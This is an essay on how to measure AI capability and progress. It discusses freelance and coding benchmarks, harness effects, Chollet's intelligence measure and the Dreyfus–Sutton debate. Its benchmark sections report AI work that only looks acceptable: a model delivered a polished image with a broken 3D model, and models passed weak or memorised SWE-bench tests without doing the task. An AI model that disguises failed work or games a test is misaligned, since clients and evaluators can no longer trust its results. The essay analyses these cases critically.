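The best agent scored 2.5% when the test came out in October 2025. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), from the Dutch site Welingelichte Kringen, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 leads the 10 November leaderboard with 41.3%, almost twice the score of the next model.

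Better working conditions explain some of the rise. The first agents had a budget of $30 per project, and many had only an hour. By July they had up to 24 hours, a budget of $50 or $150, more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. But conditions can't explain all of the rise, because Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% after the testers had extended the time limit and installed more software.

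A client wouldn't care whether the improvement came from the model or its harness, but would care whether the work held up under close inspection. One project asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed. The Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge, which scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, while human judges scored it at 6.25%. An AI judge that can't operate the design software is likely to miss this kind of fake.

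The 41.3% is a share of these projects and should not be read as a share of all remote work. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* explains that the test leaves out jobs that involve talking to clients, physical work, or waiting a long time to see whether the result was any good. The automation rate also gives a $50 job the same weight as a $10,000 one. Mazeika and colleagues offer a second measure, *autoflation*, which is how far the total cost falls if the client always picks the cheapest acceptable option:

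$$\text{autoflation} = 1 - \frac{\sum \min(C_H, C_{AI})}{\sum C_H}$$

Here $C_H$ is the freelancer's price and $C_{AI}$ is the cost of using AI, which counts as infinite if the AI fails. Suppose three projects cost $100, $200 and $1,000. If AI completes the first two for $50 each and fails the third, its automation rate is 67%, but the total cost falls only from $1,300 to $1,100, or by 15%. The formula also ignores the money spent on the failed attempt and the time the client spends discovering the failure, so it overstates the savings.

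AI looks much better on OpenAI's GDPval. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* describes how professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks from 44 occupations, and expert graders compared AI and human work without knowing which was which. When OpenAI introduced the test in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 came close to matching the professionals. By February 2026, graders rated GPT-5.2 Pro's work as good as or better than the professionals' in 74% of comparisons.

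At that time the best RLI score was only 4%, although both tests are meant to measure economically valuable work. Brand and Burnham (2026) compare the two designs in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*

| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks | 240 real freelance projects | 1,320 tasks written by experts |
| Typical work | Design, video and other visual work | Research and writing |
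| Average human time | 29 hours | 7 hours |
| Best score, February 2026 | 4% | 74% |

Much of the difference probably comes from the kind of work, since models were generally weaker with images and video than with text. The longer time humans needed probably matters less, because the Center for AI Safety found no drop in success on longer projects in the RLI. A few GDPval tasks have also become easier over time. One requires an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a model with web access can now look up what happened.

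Both tests give the AI all the information it needs at the start and let it submit its work once, without asking the client questions or getting feedback. Brand and Burnham therefore expect that an AI with high scores would lead workers to delegate more tasks and spend more time checking the results, but would not replace whole jobs. OpenAI has since built GDPval v2, which has longer assignments from consulting, finance and design. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor, but a client cannot tell from such a gain how often the work is good enough to use.

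A model that succeeds at separate projects may still not be a good employee. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research organisation. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even Fable 5.2, which was leading the RLI at about the same time.

### Surveys and company records

Surveys can reach far more people than a trial, but their most common question, whether someone uses AI, is a poor measure of its value. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. The study behind these figures estimated that it raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Those gains are a quarter of the corresponding shares of hours, which amounts to a 25% gain for every hour of use. The figures are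 old, but anyone who reads that some percentage of people or companies "use AI" should still ask how many hours they use it for.

Some of that use creates work for other people. *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (Jones, 2025) reports a survey of 1,150 American workers by the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford's Social Media Lab. In the previous month, 40% had received "workslop", meaning poor AI-generated work that they or a colleague then had to redo. The senders might still truthfully report in another survey that AI had saved them time.

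Company records avoid the problem of faulty memory, but they usually measure activity rather than usefulness. METR notes that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, wrote about 4% of the changes that developers recorded on the code-sharing site GitHub in early 2026. This figure shows that people use the tool a lot, but not how much of the code they needed or would have written anyway. An AI that splits one change into three would also raise the count without producing anything more.

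Estimating AI's value requires working out what would have happened without it. METR attempted this inside Anthropic in November 2026. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR estimated that AI was making the company's AI research and development about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to three times. That is far more than METR measured in its trials, but those trials covered older tools and mostly different work. Anthropic also has strong reasons to use its own models well, so the estimate may be a poor guide to the effect at an ordinary company.

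Records of hiring and spending show what employers and clients will pay for. In *Work at the Frontier* (2026), OpenAI and Upwork found that AI-related freelance projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. Nine years after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, the Mayo Clinic had 55% more radiologists and was using more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, according to Prospect. Hinton has since withdrawn the prediction. The numbers are good evidence against rapid replacement, but they can't show how many radiologists the clinic would have needed without AI.

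### Easy but useful, hard but not

Judging the same kind of system by usefulness and by difficulty often leads to opposite conclusions. Some of the RLI projects that AI completed early on involved finding data. Few people would be impressed that a computer can look things up and put them in order, but clients had paid freelancers to do it, so an AI that does it reliably saves them money.

At the other extreme, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the models formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, which means translating it into a form that a computer can check line by line. This is extremely hard. But mathematicians already accepted the proof, so few people outside mathematics can do anything with the result today. (OpenAI's proofs of 2026 raise the same issue on a larger scale.)

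People who judge by usefulness can still find such work impressive. The software developer Shore, in *AlphaCode and the Future of Programming*, called AlphaCode a very impressive achievement, even though he considered algorithms and mathematics a very small part of what programmers do. Like the developer who commented on Aaronson's post, he thought the core of the job was working out what people want.

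### When low use is evidence of low capability

The main objection to judging by use is that people may ignore a system for reasons unrelated to its abilities. It may be too expensive, or awkward to connect to a company's existing software. The law may forbid it, or people may be used to doing things another way.

Narayanan and Kapoor themselves provide some of the best evidence for this objection. Electric generators barely affected productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they redesigned their buildings around production lines, trained workers differently and gave them more freedom. Anyone who judged electricity by factory output during those decades would have badly underestimated it, even with accurate figures.

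A change in price can change how impressive a model seems even when its ability hardly changes. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 percentage points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. Businesses that couldn't afford the older model might start using the new one, and adoption would then rise much more than ability did.

The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's points about benchmarks, reliability and slow adoption, but argues that they use these points to understate the impact AI will have.

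One good reply from those who judge by use is that many obstacles to adoption are failures of the AI system itself. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or insurance risk, and found that most relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. They think safety is a major reason, because it is hard to test a complex model for every situation it will encounter. A hospital that rejects a model like Epic's may be cautious because the model is bad. Similarly, an AI that lacks knowledge held only by experienced staff can't yet do a job that requires it.

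The other reply is that AI's benefits and harms come mostly from its use. An economist who wants to know what AI did to wages this year needs to know what companies did with it, and a model's unused abilities are irrelevant to that question. This argument is convincing about present effects, but it doesn't show that a model with few users is weak. Someone deciding whether to invest in AI or regulate it also needs to know what the model could do.

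Low use is strong evidence of low capability only when other explanations are unlikely. If people have a tool on their computers, know how to use it, pay nothing for it and still stop using it, it probably doesn't help them much. If a hospital hasn't bought a tool because a regulator hasn't approved it, that is very little evidence about what the tool can do.

Heavy use is also ambiguous evidence of usefulness. The developers who turned down METR's $50 an hour because they didn't want to work without AI clearly valued it. So did a developer in the second trial who compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. But the developers in the first trial had also expected AI to save them time, and it slowed them down. Working with AI may have become much faster since then, or AI may partly be making the work more pleasant, which is useful to the developer even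 if the employer gets nothing extra.

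## Judging by the skill behind the result

Systems can reach the same result in very different ways. A correct program might come from a system that is good at programming, or from one that tried a million programs until one passed the tests. The answer might also have been in the system's training data, or its builders might have worked out the hard part in advance. Someone judging the system by its usefulness can mostly ignore these differences, since the program is the same in each case. But only a system that is good at programming is likely to cope with a different kind of problem.

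The best argument for judging by skill is that a result shows how a system did on one task, and people usually want to know how it will do on others. Nobody can test it on all of them, so people have to infer, and whether the inference holds depends on how the system produced the result.

### Chapman's dishwasher

In his Meaningness essay, David Chapman imagines someone in the 1950s who has never heard of a dishwasher and sees one advertised on television. The advertisement shows a mother grimacing at dirty dishes, then cuts to her smiling at clean ones. The viewer could reasonably picture a two-armed robot standing at the sink and conclude that it could also vacuum the floor, change the baby and make the bed.

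A real dishwasher is a box that sprays hot water. The advertisement is accurate, and Chapman's own machine gets glasses shinier than he can. But spraying water doesn't help with making a bed. The cut also hides what would be the hardest part of the job for a robot, picking up greasy dishes from an untidy pile. The owner does that while loading the machine, and it is so easy for people that the viewer doesn't think to ask about it.

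Chapman thinks spectacular AI demonstrations often mislead people in this way, though the builders rarely intend it. To judge a system, he guesses how it does the task in the demonstration, then asks which other tasks it could do the same way.

The viewer's reasoning would have worked for a person. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) uses chess to explain why. Nobody is born knowing how to play, so someone who plays well must have learned, and the ability they used to learn chess would have let them learn many other things. A chess program can reach the same level without any such ability, because its designers did the learning. Chollet therefore rejects the usual complaint about the AI effect, that critics change the standard for intelligence whenever a machine meets it. He thinks this confuses the intelligence of the people who wrote the program with the program itself.

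### Chollet's measure of intelligence

Chollet calls performance on a task "skill", however the system achieved it, and reserves "intelligence" for how efficiently a system acquires new skills. The skill criterion is stricter than his "skill", since it gives no credit for competence that belongs to the builders. But it is less strict than his "intelligence", since a program that needed millions of practice games to become a good player still counts as skilled.

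He separates the two because developers can "buy" as much skill as they like with built-in knowledge or training data. His measure therefore divides what a system achieves by the information it needed. Slightly simplified, it is

$$I = \underset{T}{\text{Avg}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} p_C\,\frac{G}{P + E}\right]$$

The average is over a chosen set of tasks, and the terms for each task $T$ are:

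- $\theta_T$ is the score that counts as solving the task, and $\omega_T$ is the value the evaluator places on solving it.
- $C$ is a possible course of training that brings the system up to that score, and $p_C$ is its probability. A system that learns the task only some of the time therefore gets less credit.
- $P$, for *priors*, is the share of the solution that the system contains before training. If the shortest program that solves the task is 1,000 bits long, and someone who already has the system needs only 200 more bits to write it, $P$ is 0.8.
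- $E$, for *experience*, is the relevant information that the system receives in training and didn't already have, as a multiple of the solution's length.
- $G$, for *generalisation difficulty*, is the share of the solution still missing from the untrained system and the simplest program that gets every training example right.

A task has high generalisation difficulty when the simplest rule that fits the training examples isn't enough to solve it. Chollet illustrates this with points on a line. A system learns that the point at −0.75 is "false" and the point at 0.15 is "true". The simplest rule that fits both is that positive numbers are true. The next point, at −0.1, is also true, so that rule fails. A longer program that stored both examples and copied the label of the nearer one would have got it right.

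Suppose three systems reach the same score on a new game, and each always succeeds in learning it. With $\omega_T\theta_T$ set to 1, the measure might look like this:

| System | $P$ | $E$ | $G$ | Contribution to $I$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Builders supplied most of the solution | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Fast learner | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Slow learner | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.28 |

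The three systems would tie on a leaderboard, but on Chollet's measure the fast learner scores ten times as high as the system whose builders did most of the work.

Nobody can calculate these numbers exactly for a real system, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for a task. Chollet offers the formula as a guide to research and test design, and doesn't claim it is the only correct definition. The formula also ignores computing power, so trying a billion possibilities before each move doesn't lower a system's score, as long as the system needs little built-in knowledge or training. Chollet mentions computing, time and energy as factors that others might add.

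### Counting what a result cost

Martínez-Plumed, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress*, do count computing, along with data, expert knowledge, software, hardware, network facilities, time and the human labour of teaching or overseeing the system. In the simplest case, the system's value to a user is

$$U = B(\psi) - \sum_x C_x(r_x)$$

Here $\psi$ is the system's performance, $B$ is the value of that performance to the user, $r_x$ is the amount of each resource, and $C_x$ is its cost.

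Users place different values on performance, so there is often no single best system. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues therefore use the *Pareto front*, which is the set of systems that no other system beats outright. One system beats another outright if it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. Suppose two systems solve a set of problems:

| | Problems solved | Computing | Expert help |
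| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System A | 90% | $2,000 | 40 hours |
| System B | 80% | $1,000 | 5 hours |

Both are on the front, since A solves more and B costs less. If an expert costs $100 an hour, A costs $6,000 in total and B costs $1,500. A is the better choice for anyone who gains more than $450 from each extra percentage point. Suppose A's developers then release a version that still solves 90% for $2,000 of computing but needs only ten hours of help. The new version gets the same score at a lower total cost, and the system does more of the work itself, but a chart of scores would show no progress.

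Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, makes a similar point about human help. Other things being equal, he considers a result more impressive if people had to adjust the system less to get it, or if a non-expert could have got it without a graduate student's labour. He also suggests talking about several "states of the art", such as the best performance on an ordinary computer and the best on the world's largest cluster.

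Costs also depend on how often people reuse the work. Early speech recognition systems needed hours of adjustment for each user, and later ones didn't. If one system costs $1 million to build and $1,000 to adapt to each customer, and a more general one costs $3 million to build and $10 to adapt, the general one is cheaper beyond about 2,000 customers.

However, a system can use few resources without being skilled. Looking up a memorised answer takes hardly any computing and no supervision, so a system trained on the test questions could appear on the Pareto front as highly efficient. Measuring computing and supervision reveals mass search and human help, but detecting memorised answers requires a different check.

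### How much of AlphaGo was hardware

AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, beat the European champion Fan Hui in all five of their formal games. In March 2016, it was about to play Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. The day before that match, Brundage tried to work out in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* how much of the credit should go to the program's methods.

The largest version of AlphaGo ran on 1,920 processors and 280 graphics chips, reportedly far more than any earlier Go program had used. The smallest version DeepMind tested, with 48 processors and one graphics chip, was at best slightly stronger than the leading programs before it. More hardware alone raised AlphaGo's Elo rating from about 2,200 to well over 3,000, or from amateur to professional strength. On the standard Elo scale, a player 800 points ahead can expect to score about 99%.

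AlphaGo also had a team of 15 to 20 people, some of them experts in computer Go, while Facebook's rival program had one or two. AlphaGo learned from a large collection of human games, and people had designed some of its features by hand. Brundage thought all this made the result slightly less impressive. He would have been more impressed if DeepMind had applied DQN, its existing program for Atari games, to Go and done equally well.

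He still considered AlphaGo impressive. Even without searching ahead through possible moves, it beat every earlier program that did search, so its neural networks had real skill at Go. The gains from extra hardware were also important because they suggested that the same methods could go well beyond human ability.

After AlphaGo beat Lee, DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues estimate that it played better, and with less computing, than the version that beat Fan. AlphaZero used a similar approach to master chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go. It was not on their Pareto front for Go, but they call it a breakthrough because it could learn several games.

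Brundage had said that success through self-play alone, or in other games, should raise people's opinion of the methods. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero later met those conditions. They show that the approach didn't depend on human games, though not that the original AlphaGo could have managed without them.

### Memorised answers and faulty tests in SWE-bench

SWE-bench Verified was a standard test of AI programming for a while. Its 500 problems come from real bug reports and requests in open-source Python projects. A model receives the description and the code, and its changes have to pass tests it can't see. OpenAI released this version in 2024, after experts checked 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench and removed those with unfair tests or unclear instructions.

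OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company has stopped reporting scores on this benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI examined 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, but the description never mentioned that name, so a programmer who fixed the bug correctly and chose another name would fail.

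Those 82 problems are 16.4% of the set. A model that solved all the others and none of these would score 83.6%, so 80.9% was already close to the most a capable programmer could expect. The flat scores of early 2026 were therefore poor evidence that AI programming had stopped improving.

The other fault inflated the scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each problem, for up to 15 turns. All three recalled some of the material. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the exact fix for one problem, including the line numbers, when given only the problem's ID.

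These checks prove that models had seen some of the answers, but they don't show how much this raised their scores. OpenAI also found that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, and concluded that further gains increasingly reflected exposure to the test.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, then withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best score on the new test's 731 public problems had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated review, with a researcher making the final judgement, found that 27.4% of the problems were broken. Human engineers found that 34.1% were.

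If no model could pass a broken problem, the best possible score would be between 66% and 73%. The 80.3% score must therefore include passes on some broken problems. One reason is that some tests were too weak, so a model could pass without finishing the job. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the set. A rise of 57 points in eight months probably still includes a lot of real progress, but nobody can tell how much from the score alone.

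### GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses

Chollet published his measure with a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. The puzzles require only basic knowledge of the kind people are thought to be born with, so neither humans nor machines can do better by having studied more. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple games and doesn't tell the player the rules or even the goal.

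The score depends on how few actions a system takes. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula for one level, where $h$ is the number of actions by a good human player and $a$ is the number by the AI:

$$\text{score} = \min\left(1, \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

An AI that needs ten times as many actions as the person it is compared with scores 1%, so blind trial and error scores close to zero. In Chollet's terms, the score penalises experience but not computing, since there is no limit on how long the AI can think between actions. The score also doesn't measure how much a model learned about similar games during training, which would count as priors.

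When the test came out in March, every leading model scored below 1%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the Standard harness and 99.9% under the Provider Adapter harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, lets the model carry forward notes it writes to itself but doesn't keep the rest of its reasoning. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features OpenAI built for its models. It keeps the model's private reasoning from one action to the next and condenses the history when it gets too long.

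| Astra's setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum reasoning | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High reasoning | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| No extra reasoning | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |

At every setting, the Provider Adapter produced a higher score for less money. On the Pareto test, the Standard harness loses outright.

Whether the higher score is a fair measure of Astra's skill depends on what the harness adds. Duke University helped ARC Prize test a harness written by hand for a known game. With it, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Its writers had supplied the strategy. OpenAI's memory features, which the company also uses in its ordinary products, contain nothing about any particular game. Astra still had to work out the rules, so the 99.9% is mostly its own achievement.

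OpenAI had argued for these features in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). At the time, ARC Prize's harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each time. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI benefits from the change, but a person who forgot every plan after each move would also play badly.

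The Standard score is still the right one for comparing models from different companies. When Astra came out, many people compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the site had made the same comparison. Under the Standard harness, Astra's 62.7% is eight times Sol's score, which is still a large improvement.

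Astra also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels when it used the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines. It now thinks that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people do once they understand a game. In a separate test that let Astra run its own code, it wrote a maze solver for one game, then added programs for combat and for moving guards. Astra invented these tools itself, so they are better evidence of skill than the hand-written harness. But the human players had no such tools, so that test doesn't support a direct comparison.

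Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about AI, also found the system impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026). His main question was how robust Astra's ability to build models of unfamiliar games would prove, and he thought outsiders knew too little about how it works to judge. ARC Prize points out that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

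### Human help in a scientific discovery

A model's contribution can be hard to separate from human help when the model works from other people's findings. Suppose a company announces that its AI helped discover a new enzyme, and a group of biologists replies that they had studied the enzyme for years and given the AI their findings.

Both accounts could be true, because "helped" covers anything from tidying up a conclusion to having the central idea. The enzyme is equally valuable either way. But if the group's findings already pointed to the answer, the discovery is weak evidence that the AI could make another in a field without years of prior work. A good check is to give the same findings to biologists who haven't seen them. If most quickly draw the same conclusion, the AI's contribution was small. It would also help to give the AI the original question without the findings.

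### When the method matters

People who care about results can reply that an AI's effects depend on what it does. A program that finds a password after ten million guesses gets into the account, as does one that guesses it the first time, so someone deciding how to protect the account should worry about both.

They can also say that tools and search are part of the system. Accountants are usually tested with a calculator, and most customers never use a bare model. OpenAI makes this argument about its memory settings and recommends testing models the way people use them. The boundary between a model and its harness also changes over time. Prompting a model to reason step by step began as an outside technique, and developers later built it into the models. ARC Prize expects the same to happen to the best ideas from today's harnesses.

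Chollet partly agrees. He calls performance on a task a perfectly appropriate measure when people only want the system to do that task as specified. A dishwasher's owner wants clean dishes, so it doesn't matter that the machine can't make a bed. The method matters when the task changes, or when someone uses the result to predict what the system will do on other tasks.

Mass search is a fair way to get a result if the system can recognise a correct answer. AlphaCode could discard most of its candidate programs because each problem came with worked examples. Without such a check, the user has to find the good candidate among many, which may take most of the effort. Memorised answers are fine for questions that keep coming back unchanged, such as the boiling point of a chemical, but they make a test of problem-solving meaningless. Human help is fine if it will still be there when the customer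 uses the system and the price includes it. Years of research by a group of biologists, for example, would be hard to supply with every copy of a model.

A company choosing a programming assistant doesn't need to decide how much of the credit for a result belongs to the model. It can test each product with the tools its staff will use, on recent bugs from its own private code, and count the hours they spend correcting the results. Those bugs are unlikely to be in anyone's training data, and they are close to the work the company wants done. A government judging what the same model could do in a biology laboratory has no comparable test, so it needs to know how the model got its results.

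## Judging by future usefulness

Researchers can get very excited about a model that fails half its tests, even though a company choosing a programming assistant would have no reason to pick one that did. About five years ago, OpenAI trained a model to solve school mathematics problems and gave the same test to a group of children aged nine to 12. According to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*, the children scored 60% and the model scored 55%, and the researchers were elated. Mark Chen, now OpenAI's chief research officer, remembers jumping up and down "for things that we would laugh at now".

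The model had no practical use, since the problems were easy and it got nearly half of them wrong. It mattered because of its successors, which were solving research problems by 2026. Many important technologies were just as weak at first. The first aeroplane would have failed a test of immediate usefulness, as would the machines that never flew.

Aaronson makes this point with a parody in *On overexcitable children* (March 2023). The Wright brothers are circling an Ohio cornfield while local parents explain to their children why the flying machine doesn't matter. They say that it is small and crashes a lot, that it doesn't explain how birds fly, and that hot-air balloons have existed for a century. Most of these complaints are true, but they are useless for predicting what aircraft would later do.

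Aaronson also gives a real example. ChatGPT got a D on a midterm exam set by the economist Bryan Caplan, who then bet that no AI would get A's on his exams before 2029. Three months later, GPT-4 got an A on the same exam, and Caplan publicly admitted he was wrong.

Some of Aaronson's readers were unimpressed by the analogy. One said that people had used it millions of times to defend wild ideas, most of them stupid. Another thought that current AI was more like the failed aircraft that came before the Wrights'. Aaronson replied that the aeroplane was now flying around the cornfield. His reply was reasonable for GPT-4, but the readers were right about the analogy. People remember the Wrights because they succeeded, but inventions that failed also looked weak at first. Valuing a weak result for its future requires some reason to think that it will lead to something useful.

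### Three ways a result can lead somewhere

Other people may reuse the method, as Nvidia's researchers did when they built AlphaCode's sampling and clustering into their own contest system. The original score matters little here, as long as the method works outside the task it was made for.

The same approach may also improve with scale, meaning more computing power, more data or a larger model. In that case, the change in score as the system grows is the most informative evidence. Even a very low score can be promising if it rises steadily with scale.

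Or the finding may open new questions, which can happen even when a project fails. By the mid-1960s, five American government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation without getting a system that translated well. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that the research had mainly revealed how complex grammar and meaning are. Harvard's group dropped Russian and concentrated on English syntax. (Mathematicians' follow-ups to OpenAI's proofs of 2026 could have this kind of value too.)

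### The first-step fallacy

Dreyfus thought that AI researchers were far too quick to see early successes as signs of further progress. He looked at game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition, and in most of them he found dramatic early success on simple tasks, followed by diminishing returns and disappointment. He compared the results with the researchers' own predictions. Herbert Gelernter, for example, built a program in 1959 that proved theorems in school geometry. A year later he wrote that hardly any expert would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but machines were not doing so by then.

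The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had a good explanation for what went wrong in machine translation. Researchers quickly solved many problems and assumed they had nearly finished, but those were the easy ones, and the few that remained were very hard.

Calling a result a first step assumes that the remaining steps exist. Dreyfus calls this the "first-step fallacy", a name he credits to Bar-Hillel, and writes that "first step thinking has the idea of a successful last step built in". In 1965 he complained that if progress just means getting closer to the goal, "the first man to climb a tree could claim tangible progress" towards the moon. The climber does get closer, and careful measurements of his height would show a steady upward trend, but they wouldn't show that the tree ends.

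Dreyfus also had a specific reason for thinking that AI's methods could only go so far. A chess player notices that part of the board looks promising and only then works through the possible moves. The programs of the time could only work through moves, and the number of possibilities grows exponentially with each move ahead. Dreyfus expected computers to do well on fully specified problems such as tic-tac-toe and simple logic, and to fail at ordinary language, where meaning depends on context that nobody has written down.

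A review in The New York Review of Books agreed that small successes had made researchers overconfident, but questioned whether much of this was significant. Failed predictions show that the people who made them were bad at forecasting, but are weaker evidence about what machines can do.

### Where Sutton and Dreyfus disagree

The best-known argument for optimism about scale is Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton argues that building researchers' own knowledge of a subject into AI systems always helps in the short term, but that progress eventually levels off and a breakthrough then comes from search or learning with far more computing. He attributes this pattern to the exponentially falling cost of computing, which researchers tend to treat as fixed for the length of a project.

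In the 1970s, for instance, the American defence research agency DARPA sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Others used statistical models, which needed much more computing, and these won. Sutton finds similar histories in chess, Go and computer vision.

Sutton and Dreyfus partly agree. In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1992) argues against the idea that a computer "programmed with rules and facts" might be intelligent. Sutton also thinks that programming in what we know fails in the long run. In an essay, Dreyfus and his brother Stuart distinguish the tradition that represents the world with symbols from a rival one based on statistics and networks modelled on the brain. The learning systems Sutton favours mostly descend from the second.

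Dreyfus and Sutton disagree about search and extrapolation. Dreyfus thought that searching through possibilities would fail in games such as chess unless something else first picked out the promising ones. Sutton considers search one of the two methods, along with learning, that seem to scale arbitrarily. He treats 70 years of success with these methods as a reason to expect more, but Dreyfus thought that past success gives no assurance about obstacles ahead. In 2012 Dreyfus still saw no reason to think that the field was making progress towards AI.

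Sutton's evidence doesn't fully answer him, because it only compares methods with each other. It shows that if anything solves a problem, a general method with a lot of computing is a good bet, but not that the method will solve it, or when. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that computing plus general methods keeps winning, but asks which problems this is limited to. Sutton's four main examples all have a clear measure of success, such as a won game or a correctly transcribed word, which many jobs lack.

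### Deep Blue, AlexNet and GPT-2

IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a six-game match in 1997 by examining about 200 million chess positions a second on specially built chips. Sutton recalls that researchers who had tried to give programs a human understanding of chess were dismayed and said brute force might have won this time but was not a general strategy.

Deep Blue's critics were right about the machine itself. Its chips could only play chess, experts had helped to tune how it evaluated positions, and IBM retired it. But later programs still relied on large-scale search. In 2006 one running on an ordinary PC beat the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, and AlphaGo combined search with neural networks that picked out promising moves. Dreyfus had therefore underestimated what search could do in chess, though AlphaGo's combination is fairly close to his description of how people play.

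AlexNet was a neural network that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered in the 2012 ImageNet contest, where programs sort photographs into a thousand categories. Its top five guesses missed the right category for 15.3% of the pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The team trained it in about a week on two graphics cards made for video games.

At the contest's workshop, vision researchers argued about how much this success meant. Labelling a photograph is easier than finding every object in a cluttered scene, and nobody knew whether the method would carry over to the harder task. Ross Girshick and colleagues at Berkeley adapted a network trained on ImageNet to find objects, and it beat the best previous result by more than 30% in relative terms. They published this about a year after the contest, so by then researchers could see that the method transferred.

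A reader looking for new ideas might have underrated AlexNet. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) argues that deep learning took over because it made unusually good use of large datasets and faster computers, not because of any major intellectual advance.

GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019, learned to predict the next word in text from millions of web pages. It could then answer questions, summarise articles and translate without special training, but did all three badly. On one set of factual questions, it got 4.1% right. OpenAI wrote in its paper that the model's performance on such tasks was far from usable in practice. Much of the public argument was about OpenAI's decision to hold back the full model for fear of misuse, which many researchers considered an overreaction.

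The 4.1% looks more interesting when compared with the smallest version of the model, which got less than 1% right. Both versions had the same basic design, so the larger one probably did better because of its size. In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as the larger model, and ChatGPT was later developed from GPT-3. People in 2019 had evidence that size helped, but they couldn't have known how far the improvement would continue.

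| System | Result | What observers doubted | What people built on it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deep Blue | Beat the world chess champion | That brute-force search was a general strategy | Little from the machine itself, though large-scale search continued |
| AlexNet | Cut errors in labelling photographs by about two fifths | That it would work on other vision tasks | Most computer vision of the following decade |
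| GPT-2 | Did many language tasks badly without special training | That it was as dangerous as OpenAI feared | GPT-3, then ChatGPT |

AlexNet and GPT-2 support Sutton, but they are famous because so much came of them. Gelernter's geometry program should be counted alongside them. Machines did eventually prove interesting theorems in number theory, but about 60 years late and by very different methods. Dreyfus had allowed for this, writing that we did learn to turn lead into gold, but only after we gave up alchemy. A proper test of Sutton and Dreyfus would need every result that looked equally promising at the time, including those now forgotten.

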